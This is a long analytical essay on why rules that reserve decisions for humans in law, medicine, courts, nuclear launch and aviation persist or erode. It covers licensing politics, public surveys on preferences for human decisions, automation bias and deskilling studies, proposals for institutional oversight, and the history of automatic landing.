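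Language models are unreliable raters in any case. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, had models classify tasks without evidence, as Gao and Huang did. Changing only the setting that controls randomness altered more than 20 per cent of the labels. When the models were given news articles and research abstracts, the figure fell below 1.6 per cent. *The Delegation Divide* (2026), an index built with the same kind of rater, adds that a model may overrate how easily people can delegate work in fields it knows well, such as software, and that its answers depend on how the prompt addresses it. Gao and Huang averaged the ratings of four models, which reduces the effect of any one model's quirks but does not remove errors the models share.

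### Whose interests the rules protect

Critics of licensing argue that it protects incomes rather than the public. Hartley and Kleiner (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations*, compared 44 countries and found that licensed workers earn 6 to 19 per cent more than similar workers without a licence. Carollo and colleagues found that American states were more likely to regulate an occupation after immigration increased competition in it. In nine large occupations, the founding of a state professional association raised the chance of regulation by more than 20 percentage points within five years. Licensing can also make it harder for people displaced by machines to find new work. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, cites research finding that looser licensing offset more than 90 per cent of the harm robots did to workers' chances of moving up the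 income ladder.

Carollo and colleagues found that states licensed an occupation earlier and more often when mistakes could seriously hurt customers, and they conclude that public and private motives worked together. Over time, though, licensing spread to work where the case for protecting consumers was weaker.

A second reply is that selfish motives may weaken the case for the rules but don't weaken the explanation of why carve-outs last. A carve-out lasts if somebody can block change and has a reason to, and a higher income is a strong reason. Radiologists have an association, but the many patients who might gain from cheaper automated care are unorganised. This reply is convincing but incomplete. Higher incomes also make human workers more expensive, so employers save more by getting round the rules. A weak public case for the rules also matters when a legislature decides whether to keep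 them.

### When institutions open the boundary

Texas lawmakers made such a decision in 1999. In January of that year, a federal judge had ruled that Quicken Family Lawyer, a program for preparing wills and other documents, was practising law without a licence, and had banned its sale in the state. The committee that brought the case had six attorneys and three lay citizens, according to Quimbee's summary of *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc.*

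The legislature took up a bill to exempt such software. The House Research Organization's *Exemptions for legal self-help materials from law practice definition* (1999) records that two software companies sent witnesses in favour, that the State Bar's witness took no side, and that nobody testified against. Much of the argument was about the burden of proof. Supporters said there were no documented consumer complaints about self-help materials. Opponents replied that smaller publishers would enter the market with no guarantee that their advice was accurate.

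The bill became law, exempting the product as long as it carries a clear notice that it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice. In June the Fifth Circuit lifted the ban because the legislature had changed the definition of practising law (*Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology, Inc*, 1999). The committee that enforced the old definition had no power to veto the new one.

Japan may loosen a similar boundary. The Korean journalist Jeong (2026), in *Japan to Ease Rules on AI in Lawyers' and Tax Accountants' Work*, reports that the government plans to revise its bans on unlicensed legal and tax practice so that they don't hold back AI services. It intends to settle the principles by the end of the year.

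### What the view predicts

If institutions maintain boundaries, those boundaries should erode when a veto is lost or the burden of proof shifts, rather than when automation becomes more accurate. Texas fits this prediction, since the boundary moved within six months and neither court based its decision on improvements in the program. But capability and competition mattered there too. Software companies would not have lobbied for a program nobody wanted to buy, and the bill's supporters warned that Texan shops would lose sales to other states, six of which already protected such products.

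A machine's accuracy should matter most where liability is the only barrier, because more accurate machines reduce expected damages. It should matter less where a board can refuse the machine regardless of the evidence. Where the maker bears the burden of proof, accuracy should matter only once the machine has been tested in a trial large enough to detect it.

The view would be weakened if carve-outs regularly lost their effect soon after automated systems became much more accurate, even though the same people kept their vetoes and the burden of proof had not shifted. It would also be weakened if carve-outs usually survived long after their defenders had lost the power to block change. Proponents of the view can too easily explain away a failure by deciding afterwards that the veto was never real, so they have to identify who can block a change, and who must prove what, before the boundary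 moves.

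## The view that boundaries last where people want a human to decide

A veto explains how a carve-out can survive, but not why anyone would still want it once the machine is plainly better. One answer is that people sometimes care who makes a decision as well as how it turns out. A defendant may want a person to pass sentence even if a program would make fewer mistakes, and making the program more accurate would not satisfy that preference.

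### Preferences and principles

Susskind, whose idea of task encroachment supports the opposite view, accepts that two kinds of limit could slow that encroachment. One kind, "preference limits", arises where people would rather have a human do something. Chess programs have outplayed the world champion since 1997, yet chess is more popular than ever because spectators want to watch people compete. A dying patient may want the company of someone who feels their distress, and Susskind argues that machines can so far only detect it.

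"Moral limits" arise where people believe a human ought to do the task. Some philosophers think only rational beings can exercise moral judgement and that a machine can at best copy it. Others think only a person can bear responsibility for the result, or that a judge owes the accused a kind of solidarity that depends on both being human.

People who prefer a human may still accept a machine if it performs enough better. Suppose a patient would give up a human doctor only for software that makes at least three fewer wrong diagnoses per hundred. If the doctor gets ten wrong, the software can get at most seven wrong. But if the doctor gets only two wrong, even perfect software can't meet the patient's condition, and the preference can last indefinitely. A mild preference may protect a carve-out for a long time in a field where people already perform very well, unless the machine is also much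 cheaper.

Susskind thinks a moral limit is secure only if the reasoning behind it ignores outcomes. If that reasoning gives accuracy any weight, a high enough level of accuracy will eventually outweigh the other considerations.

### Goals that people form by taking part

*The Boundaries of Automation* (Fourati, Schütze and colleagues, 2026) gives a further reason to keep people involved, one that applies even if nobody values human involvement for its own sake. The paper distinguishes three grounds for keeping people in a process.

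| Ground | Why a person takes part | Does it outlast better AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | The AI makes mistakes, or people add something it lacks, such as a sense of taste when developing food | No, unless some useful difference remains |
| Normative | Someone has to answer for the result, or learns by doing the work | Yes, as long as people still value taking part |
| Emergence | Nobody can fully specify the goal until people have seen and compared some options | Yes |

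In their example of emergence, a user asks an AI for a picture of a modern coffee shop, then realises after seeing some drafts that they want a quiet neighbourhood café instead. The goal at the next step, *G*(*t*+1), depends on the whole history of drafts, comparisons and reactions up to step *t*, whereas in ordinary optimisation the goal is fixed at the start. That history may reveal a goal the user already had but couldn't express, make a vague goal more precise, or replace it.

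A good enough AI might predict the change of mind and draw the café straight away. Fourati and colleagues reply that errors accumulate over a long exchange. If a system predicted each step correctly 95 per cent of the time, it would get 20 steps in a row right only 36 per cent of the time. This is not a strong reply, since the system only needs to predict where the user ends up, not every step on the way. Their better reply is that the user may reject the café because they haven't made the comparisons that would have made it appealing. If the AI then persuades them with a good explanation, the explanation has also shaped their goal, just faster than the comparisons would have.

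Fourati and colleagues expect little need for people in transcribing speech or sorting records, where the goal is clear from the start. Their theory also supports carve-outs less than it first appears to. A patient choosing between a longer life and fewer side effects may have to talk the choice through before knowing what they want, but they could do that with software instead of a doctor. Emergence is therefore a reason to involve the person whose goal is at stake, who need not be the licensed professional.

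The normative reason for requiring a human decision does apply to professionals. In their example, a physician has to approve a treatment because the physician remains responsible for it. But a legislature could make the software's maker responsible instead, so this reason may depend as much on law as on principle.

### What Americans would keep for people

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations to try to measure how many jobs people would protect on principle. Their results appear in a working paper, *Performance or Principle* (2025). *Morally Repugnant AI?* (Downes, Cranefield and Wu, 2026) describes how each person rated ten occupations, first after being told what AI can do now and then while imagining an AI that outperforms people at much lower cost. A majority supported full automation in 30.0 per cent of occupations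 with present AI and in 58.3 per cent with the better and cheaper AI.

Most of the resistance therefore seems to concern performance, although the question changed quality and cost together, so their effects can't be separated. Automating the remaining 41.7 per cent of occupations lacked majority support even in the second scenario, but people did not necessarily object to all of it on principle. To measure principled objections, Friis and Riley asked people how much they agreed with seven statements, for example that the job should stay off limits however advanced AI becomes. They averaged the answers on a scale from 1 to 7 and called automation of an occupation "morally repugnant" if the whole 95 per cent confidence interval lay above the midpoint of 4.

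About 12 per cent of occupations met that test. They include clergy, childcare workers and therapists, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, which finds that these occupations commonly involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership. *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a Harvard article republished by the Shanghai university SUFE, adds funeral directors, athletes and artists.

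Twelve per cent of 940 occupations is about 113, and the published summaries name only a few of them. At least some doctors fall outside the group, since respondents were ambivalent about sports medicine physicians. The named examples don't show whether judges, airline pilots and soldiers are in it. Respondents were also ambivalent about nuclear reactor operators, which suggests that a job isn't off limits just because mistakes are dangerous.

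The 12 per cent figure is rough, partly because each occupation received only about 25 ratings. If those ratings had a standard deviation of 1.6 points, an occupation would need an average above about 4.6 to count as repugnant, and a larger survey might add some occupations that narrowly missed. On the other hand, respondents gave up nothing by answering "never", which may have inflated the figure. The survey also asked about whole occupations, while Downes and colleagues found in their own research that professionals draw the line task by task. One academic would let AI find the key points for a lecture but not write the lecture. Someone who wants a human judge may likewise be happy for software to schedule the hearings.

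Ethical Psychology (2026) summarises a study that surveyed 500 people in each of 20 countries about AI in six occupations. The Max Planck Society's *How cultural factors shape perceptions of AI in the workplace* reports that AI judges were the most feared in nearly all of the countries, while AI doctors aroused strong fears only in some. But fear of an unfair or opaque judge is partly a worry about performance, so a machine that proved fair might reduce it.

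Kirk Bansak and Elisabeth Paulson came closer to separating the two in an experiment with 9,000 people, described in Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI Taking Search Marketers' Jobs*. Participants chose whether a human or an algorithm should decide on a defendant's release before trial. They favoured the human by 7.6 percentage points after the researchers controlled for performance. The gap was 4.3 points for loan approvals.

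Beliefs about performance made a large difference. Among people who thought humans were better at these decisions, 63 per cent chose the human for pretrial release, compared with 44 per cent of those who thought algorithms were better. Because many in the second group still chose the human, Search Engine Journal goes too far in concluding that the preference for humans is not a fixed moral stance at all. The researchers also did not assign these beliefs at random, so people who dislike algorithms for other reasons may have been more inclined to think them inaccurate.

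Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, registered a more direct test in May. Their experiment asks about 1,500 Americans how much better an AI would have to be before they accepted it as a judge or in an autonomous weapon. The answers should separate people who prefer a human but would accept a sufficiently better AI from those who object on principle and would refuse it however good it was.

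### Is there a right to a human decision?

Some lawyers would make the principle a right that any individual could invoke, as EU data protection law partly does. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that decisions about human beings involve special emotional and moral considerations. They object to the common argument that machines must be an improvement because people decide so badly, since it leaves those considerations out.

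In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) argues against a general right to have a human decide, at least where the state is deciding. Engineers choose the data and tune the model, so every machine decision already contains some human judgement. The right is therefore meaningful only if it requires a person to judge the case after the machine has classified the individual. Huq then looks for a reason to require human judgement at that point.

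Accuracy does not provide a reason to require a human decision. American courts judge accuracy across the whole system, which must keep errors to an acceptable rate, and machines often make fewer errors than people on tasks that either could perform. Errors that fall more heavily on one racial group are a serious problem, but people make such errors too, so returning the decision to them would not solve it.

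Huq finds it more plausible to start from the individual, who may feel powerless when shut out of the process and have no chance to explain why the usual rule shouldn't apply. Other possible grounds are that the state owes people reasoned, individual decisions and that automation harms society as a whole. Huq concludes that none of these justifies a general right to a human decision, and instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that would also protect due process, privacy and equality.

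This proposal still concedes something to people who want a human to decide, because Huq would keep machines out of decisions that involve moral judgements and those where nothing measurable reflects what matters. A machine could then predict whether a defendant will reoffend, but presumably could not decide what punishment the defendant deserves.

Other critics want to protect people by different means. *The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) considers possible purposes of the European right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has failed on all of them. The paper argues that the law should foster human agency in other ways because putting a human in the loop is no longer enough. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes letting people challenge an AI's decision under rules modelled on due process. That would give a dissatisfied person a remedy,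 but the machine could still decide every case that nobody challenged.

Even if Huq is right, a carve-out can last without a good philosophical justification if enough people want it. Shany (2023) finds that advocates of new human rights have relied on broad political support as well as moral claims and an analysis of the problem. *A Right to a Better Decision*, a response to Huq in The Regulatory Review, suggests that support for carve-outs may not last and that people may eventually call for AI to make government decisions.

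### Who acts on the wish for a human

Public pressure can sometimes reverse automation. Huq reports that in 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes because the community wanted people to decide where to look. The people had a far lower hit rate than the tool. This is good evidence that a community will sometimes accept worse results to have humans decide, but not that it will do so for long.

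A legal principle can have little effect when nobody enforces it, as happened in Europe. France banned court decisions based on automated personality profiles in 1978, and a European directive extended a similar right across the union in 1995. According to Huq, neither appears to have had much practical effect. Huq found only one German decision that touched on the right in the directive.

People's wishes are also a poor guide to where they adopt AI. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) asked workers which of their tasks they would like to automate. The ten occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for only 1.26 per cent of use of the chatbot Claude around the start of 2025. The figure is old and concerns workers rather than the public, but it shows that demand for automation does not by itself bring it about, and opposition may not be enough to prevent it either.

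Customers who want a human can act on that preference without any law. Parents who don't want a robot to look after their child can hire someone else, and a congregation can leave a church that replaces its priest. But defendants cannot choose another court, and citizens cannot choose another nuclear command, so they depend on institutions to keep the decision with a human. Courts may have their own reason to do so. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* reports experiments in which people granted the law less moral authority the more judges and legislators used AI.

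Attitudes may also change with experience, in either direction. People who use accurate software every day may stop minding that no human is involved. But Riley told Harvard's magazine that people might become less comfortable once automation starts, because more will then be at stake for them. According to the psychologist Inzlicht, the working paper *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* shows that attitudes to AI have shifted from preferences towards judgements of good and evil. If that continues, some objections that people would now drop for a large enough benefit may become absolute.

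### Which of the four boundaries should last

If principle is what preserves carve-outs, the four boundaries should fare differently.

| Boundary | Main reason to want a human | Who could insist on one | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Safety | Passengers and regulators | Erodes once passengers trust the machine |
| Medicine | Accuracy in diagnosis; empathy and shared goals in treatment | Patients, where they have a choice | Software takes over scans; people keep the conversations about treatment |
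| Courts | Moral judgement and responsibility | Legislatures and judges | Lasts |
| Nuclear launch | Responsibility for mass killing | The governments that hold the weapons | Lasts if leaders share the principle |

The prediction for nuclear launch is the least certain, because it rests on the moral argument alone and citizens cannot check whether their government complies. The two-pilot rule is the best place to look for evidence against this view. Passengers mainly want to arrive safely, so if the rule lasts long after they stop doubting the automation, something other than a principled wish for a human to decide is keeping it in place.

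The public can see that a judge signs a court order, but not how much the judge relied on a risk score. Public opposition to machine judges may therefore keep human judges in place without ensuring that they make the decisions.

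## The view that the human stays but stops deciding

According to the fourth explanation, most carve-outs erode gradually, as the person named in the rule contributes less and less to the decision. For example, a law can require a doctor to sign off on every scan but can't ensure that the doctor looks carefully.

The drift toward a human who stays but no longer decides suits nearly everyone involved. The hospital gets through more scans, the software's maker can call its product a mere aid, the doctor keeps a job, and the public believes a human is deciding. Vetoes and public opinion may then preserve the rule requiring a human while competition reduces the time each reviewer has.

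### What oversight rules ask of people

Green makes the fullest case for this view. His survey of 41 policies found no precise definition of "meaningful" oversight. He searched for recent laws on AI and privacy, followed up academic articles and news stories, and looked for documents from the vendors and managers of two controversial kinds of American risk tool. One kind scores criminal defendants, and the other helps staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, choose which reports of child neglect to investigate. The 41 policies comprise 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance and ten documents about the risk tools. Fourteen of the policies stress the official's discretion, but that count partly reflects where he looked, because it includes all ten risk-tool documents.

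His first finding is that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. Restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are easy to evade. Twelve of the policies let people request a human review after a decision, but many of those harmed won't know they can.

Discretion helps only if officials can tell good advice from bad, and Green cites many experiments in which people could not. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. "Meaningful" oversight is supposed to fix this by requiring explanations of the system's advice, but explanations can lead people to trust wrong advice more. People do sometimes catch bad advice, as when staff in Allegheny County overrode many of their tool's errors.

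Green also finds that oversight rules legitimise flawed systems. A city council that would reject an inaccurate algorithm may accept it if a human makes the final decision. If that person can't catch the algorithm's errors, the rule has made the public less safe by removing the council's objection to using it.

Green inferred from experiments and field studies of how people use automated systems that oversight fails. He did not measure what officials did under each of the 41 policies, so his argument depends on how well that research applies to those officials.

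### Following wrong advice

Automation bias leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person acts on the machine's wrong advice. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, describes a strict measure of errors of commission, the number of cases in which someone first judges correctly and then switches to the machine's wrong answer.

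In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, doctors trained to use AI critically still scored lower on diagnostic reasoning when some of its suggestions were wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes how 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of this training, diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes with optional suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician. The physicians given the errors scored 73.3 per cent, against 84.9 per cent for the others, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. If the errors lowered scores only in the cases that contained them, the loss in those cases was about 28 points.

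The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the physicians would have done better alone. A system that is wrong in half its cases is also far less reliable than anything a hospital would knowingly buy.

Other experiments suggest that the size of the bias varies a great deal. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people at the US Military Academy and members of the public identified aircraft, then saw a recommendation and could change their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation in 9.0 per cent of instances in one group and 3.9 per cent in the other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer of its errors when correcting them took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably.

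Telling people about the bias does not remove it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* quotes a clause of the EU's AI Act that requires overseers to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to over-rely on the output. But the physicians in Pakistan showed the bias even though they had been taught to evaluate AI output critically, and Green cites research in which it persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to check the machine.

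### Watching a machine that is nearly always right

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why supervising a machine can be harder than doing its job. She wrote about chemical plants and cockpits, where an operator watches the automatic controls and takes over if they fail.

Bainbridge noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Managers sometimes try to enforce attention by making the operator keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An operator who does notice a fault has to take over with less practice than before and little sense of what the process has been doing, just when the job calls for more skill than usual. The company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, but it asks the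 operator to judge whether those decisions are right, which she called "an impossible task".

A reviewer may encounter very few errors. Suppose software misreads one scan in 1,000 and a radiologist checks 50 a day. The radiologist will encounter one error every 20 working days on average, and none at all in more than a third of 20-day periods. At five minutes a scan, that is about 83 hours of checking for each error. Someone who approved every reading without looking at the scan would be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

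A careful reviewer can also do damage. If a radiologist catches the one error in about a thousand automated readings but wrongly overrules 1 per cent of the correct ones, the hospital exchanges one mistake for about ten. That may still be worthwhile if the one mistake was a missed tumour and the ten are unnecessary follow-up scans. But the hospital's records will show that the radiologist was wrong in most disagreements with the system.

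Now suppose the hospital halves the checking time, and the share of errors that the radiologist catches falls from 80 to 40 per cent. The hospital saves about 42 hours of work every 20 days, but it misses one more error every 50 working days and may not find out about it for years. It would have to wait 400 working days to judge the radiologist on 20 genuine errors. Each small cut in checking time looks sensible because the hospital sees the savings at once but not the losses, so the human check can become a formality without anyone wanting it to.

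The hospital could plant false readings to keep the radiologist alert. Bainbridge warned against a version of this remedy because an operator who sees the computer fail more often will stop trusting it.

### Whether people lose the skill

Bainbridge also argued that skills deteriorate without use. The first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand, and she worried that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later operators would never acquire. If this happens in medicine, doctors could eventually lose the skill to make the diagnoses that a carve-out reserves for them.

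The best-known evidence comes from Polish doctors who examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres that in late 2021 introduced software to highlight adenomas on the screen. The software was then on or off depending on the date. The study compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

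With the software on, the rate was 25.3 per cent, no better than the doctors had managed before they started using it. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in the comparison groups of earlier trials may have got worse at working without the software, which could undermine those trials where it seemed to help.

The study was not randomised, and Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme at the same time, in January 2022. This let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors could account for the fall. He also doubted that people with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in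 three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. In reply to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other critics, Budzyń and two co-authors described the work as "hypothesis-generating".

A Norwegian trial has since tested the hypothesis and found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted how often a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

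| Doctors | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Only the rise among inexperienced doctors while they used the software was statistically significant. Some of these doctors did few examinations in the last phase, and they had gained up to two years of practice by then, which could hide a loss of skill.

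Pedersen and colleagues suggest an explanation that fits both results. When the researchers measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped. The effect may therefore disappear once doctors stop using the software. If so, the Polish doctors were looking less carefully but still had the skill.

This is more reassuring about skill than about carve-outs. A hospital that adopts such software will normally keep it, so its doctors will stay in the same situation as the Polish doctors. Neither study followed people who learned the work with AI from the start, which was Bainbridge's main concern.

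Van de Sande and colleagues are less worried. In their letter about the Polish study, they argue that doctors who rely on a tool for one part of a task may turn their attention to other parts, such as inspecting the bowel more completely. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the skills needed when the tool fails or misleads. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, much as Bainbridge proposed having operators run the plant by hand for part of each shift.

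### Who gets the blame

An organisation may want to keep a human in the process even if that human catches no errors. Elish (2019) examined several well-known accidents involving automated systems, and the press coverage of them, in *Moral Crumple Zones*. She found that responsibility can fall on a person who had little control over what the system did. Her term refers to the front of a car, which crumples to protect the driver. According to a summary by EPIC, an ethnography organisation, the "moral crumple zone" protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

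Green's example is the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The three companies behind the system blamed the police officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green thinks that because the companies and the chief had decided to use the system, they were more responsible than the officers.

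The wording of a carve-out might survive partly because a rule that names a human gives the agency and the vendor someone else to blame.

Fear of blame could make a reviewer more careful, which would slow the drift. But Allan Tucker, another of the experts the Science Media Centre consulted, pointed out that a doctor who wrongly overrules an AI has to defend that decision, so agreeing may seem less risky. A doctor who wrongly agrees can put part of the blame on the machine.

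### Green's alternative

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which moves the main check from each decision to the point when an agency adopts the system. He does not want to remove the human and let algorithms run government.

In the first stage, the agency has to justify the algorithm in writing. Green would rule out some uses, including police facial recognition, however accurate the system is. For other uses, whether the algorithm is justified depends on how much individual judgement the decision requires and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests.

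| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only humans; algorithm only where research shows a benefit | Only humans |
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only humans; algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

If the agency wants people to work with the algorithm, it must show by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm, testing first members of the public and then the officials who will use it. In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the agency's report and can refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has similarly required city council approval for surveillance technology since 2018. After adopting the algorithm, the agency must keep monitoring how officials respond to it.

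The proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency and creates a new veto holder. It would also end some carve-outs openly, since Green would let a trustworthy algorithm make most routine decisions. A legislature that prefers the appearance of human control may not want to acknowledge that an algorithm is making them.

The proposal's weak point is that a laboratory study lasts hours or weeks, while drift may take years. An official who oversees an algorithm well in the trial may be signing without looking three years later. Catching this would depend on monitoring, which an agency has little incentive to do thoroughly once it has permission to use the algorithm. The proposal also covers only government, so it would not affect a private hospital or an airline.

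### People who ignore the machine

The main objection to the drift view is that people often disregard machines. Medical Economics, summarising the *JAMA* essay on autonomous AI, reports that roughly 75 per cent of studies on the subject find "algorithm aversion", a tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even when people know it is more accurate. The effect is strongest among highly trained experts such as physicians, and most carve-outs protect such experts. Judges, too, regularly depart from risk scores.

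Pedersen and colleagues suspect that aversion is one reason the software did not help the experienced doctors in Norway, some of whom found its sound signal disturbing. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch it to manual control.

Green replies that people both ignore good advice and follow bad advice because they cannot tell when the machine is right. This supports his claim that human oversight doesn't improve outcomes, but not the claim that people stop deciding. A doctor who rejects correct advice may harm patients but is still making the decision. Such aversion is therefore a problem for the drift view, unless it fades as people get used to the machine.

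### How drift would show

If this view is right, the wording of a carve-out should stay the same while reviewers, over the years, spend less time on each case and override the machine less often. The change should be greatest where reviewers see many similar cases, the machine is rarely wrong, and reviewers learn of mistakes late or never. Where decisions are rare, humans might instead keep full authority to choose, but only among options a machine has prepared, as a president might in a nuclear crisis.

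Short-term studies of doctors using software do not clearly show the drop in time spent that the view would lead one to expect. The Norwegian doctors took longer over their inspections while using the software. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians with a language model averaged 519 seconds per case and those without it averaged 565, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Neither result rules out a gradual decline over years of routine use. Faster work would not prove deference either, because experiments disagree about whether time pressure makes people rely on machines more or less, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*.

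Falling overrides are also ambiguous because the software may have improved. Suppose it makes ten errors in 1,000 cases and the reviewer catches eight. A later version makes only one error, and an equally careful reviewer catches it 80 per cent of the time. Justified overrides have fallen by 90 per cent without any drift. A better test is whether reviewers catch a smaller share of the machine's errors over time. If that share held steady for years in a busy hospital with a reliable machine, it would be strong evidence against the view.

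## Does a capable machine end the exclusion? Automatic landing and the two-pilot rule

Airliners are the longest-running test of whether a capable machine ends an exclusion. In 1965 an airliner carrying paying passengers touched down under automatic control, and within a decade some types could land in fog without a pilot touching the controls. But every large airliner still carries at least two pilots. Airlines removed the flight engineer from the cockpit over the same period, which shows that the rules on crew size can change.

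### How an airliner lands itself

An aircraft on approach follows two radio beams from the ground, which together form the instrument landing system. One beam marks the runway's centreline and the other marks a downward slope of about 3 degrees. Each beam consists of two overlapping signals with different tones. If one tone is stronger, the autopilot steers towards the weaker one until the receiver picks up both equally, which means the aircraft is on the line.

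The slope beam is no use in the last few seconds, so the autopilot switches to a radio altimeter, which measures height by bouncing a signal off the ground. At 140 knots on a 3-degree slope, an aircraft sinks at about 12 feet per second, too fast for a safe touchdown. The autopilot therefore raises the nose at a height of around 50 feet, a manoeuvre called the flare. In a typical design, the rate of descent *v* shrinks with the height *h*:

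*v* = (*h* + *b*) / *T*

With *b* = 10 feet and *T* = 5 seconds, the aircraft sinks at 12 feet per second at a height of 50 feet and at 2 feet per second at touchdown, about nine seconds later. Without *b*, the aircraft would sink ever more slowly and, in theory, never reach the runway. Meanwhile the system closes the throttles and, in a crosswind, aligns the nose with the runway. After touchdown, during roll-out, it keeps the aircraft on the centreline with the rudder and nosewheel.

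When a component breaks, a fail-passive automatic landing system disconnects without destabilizing the aircraft, and a pilot has to finish the landing or climb away. A fail-operational system can still land after losing one component because it has spare equipment, such as three autopilots, two of which can override a faulty third.

During an automatic landing, a pilot who can't see enough of the runway or its lights at the decision height must climb away. Crews with fail-passive equipment often use a decision height of 50 feet. Those with fail-operational equipment may have no decision height and instead use an alert height, commonly 100 feet. If part of the system fails above the alert height, the crew abandons the automatic landing or reverts to a higher minimum, but if it fails below that height, they let the remaining equipment finish the landing.

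When a landing has a decision height, the rules put the pilot in the loop. The autopilot would carry on if nobody touched it, but the landing may not continue without the pilot's decision. When there is no decision height, the pilot is on the loop, able to intervene but not required to make that decision. Aviation regulators accepted this change decades ago for the worst weather, and no pilot lost a job because of it.

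### From the first trials to one landing in a hundred

Fog gave Britain a strong reason to develop automatic landing. The government set up the Blind Landing Experimental Unit in 1945, and its trial aircraft were landing automatically by the early 1950s. The radio beam marking the runway's centreline was then too inaccurate near the ground, so engineers laid cables beside the runway and had the aircraft follow their magnetic field.

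On 10 June 1965 a British European Airways Trident flying from Paris to London made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers. The equipment handled the flare while the pilots kept the aircraft straight. Later Tridents had three autopilot channels and could land completely automatically. Before letting the equipment take over landing, British regulators wanted a risk of no more than one fatal accident in ten million automatic landings, roughly a tenth of the risk of landing at the time.

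Sixty years later, pilots usually estimate that about one airline landing in a hundred is automatic. Many runways lack suitable equipment, and pilots can land in stronger crosswinds than the autopilot's limits allow. Automatic landings also require controllers to leave bigger gaps between aircraft so that none disturbs the radio beams, which reduces the number of landings a busy airport can handle. Pilots also want to stay in practice. The airline saves nothing by using automatic landing in good weather, because it is already paying two people who can land.

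Even an automatic landing requires a lot of work from the crew. They must check that the runway, the aircraft and their own qualifications permit it. They select the approach, extend the flaps and landing gear, watch for failures, and decide whether to continue. Afterwards they taxi to the gate. The captain can refuse to use the system or disconnect it at any point, but in thick fog that usually means flying to another airport, because the rules generally bar manual landings without special displays.

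Automatic landing systems could land the aircraft, but pilots still flew most landings and kept command. This is weak evidence against a simple version of the capability view, because landing is a small part of what two pilots do.

### Garmin's system for pilots who cannot fly

The American instrument maker Garmin went further with its Emergency Autoland, which replaces the pilot. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the system was inspired by a 1999 crash in which a Learjet lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with an unresponsive crew. Garmin made its first fully automatic landing in 2016, and the system received US certification in 2020.

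A pilot or passenger can start the system by pressing a button. It can also start by itself, for example after a sustained automatic descent triggered by low cabin pressure. It holds the aircraft steady, or climbs to avoid terrain, while it chooses an airport. It compares airports on fixed features, such as runway dimensions, and on current wind and rain, which it receives by data link. The system then flies to the chosen airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

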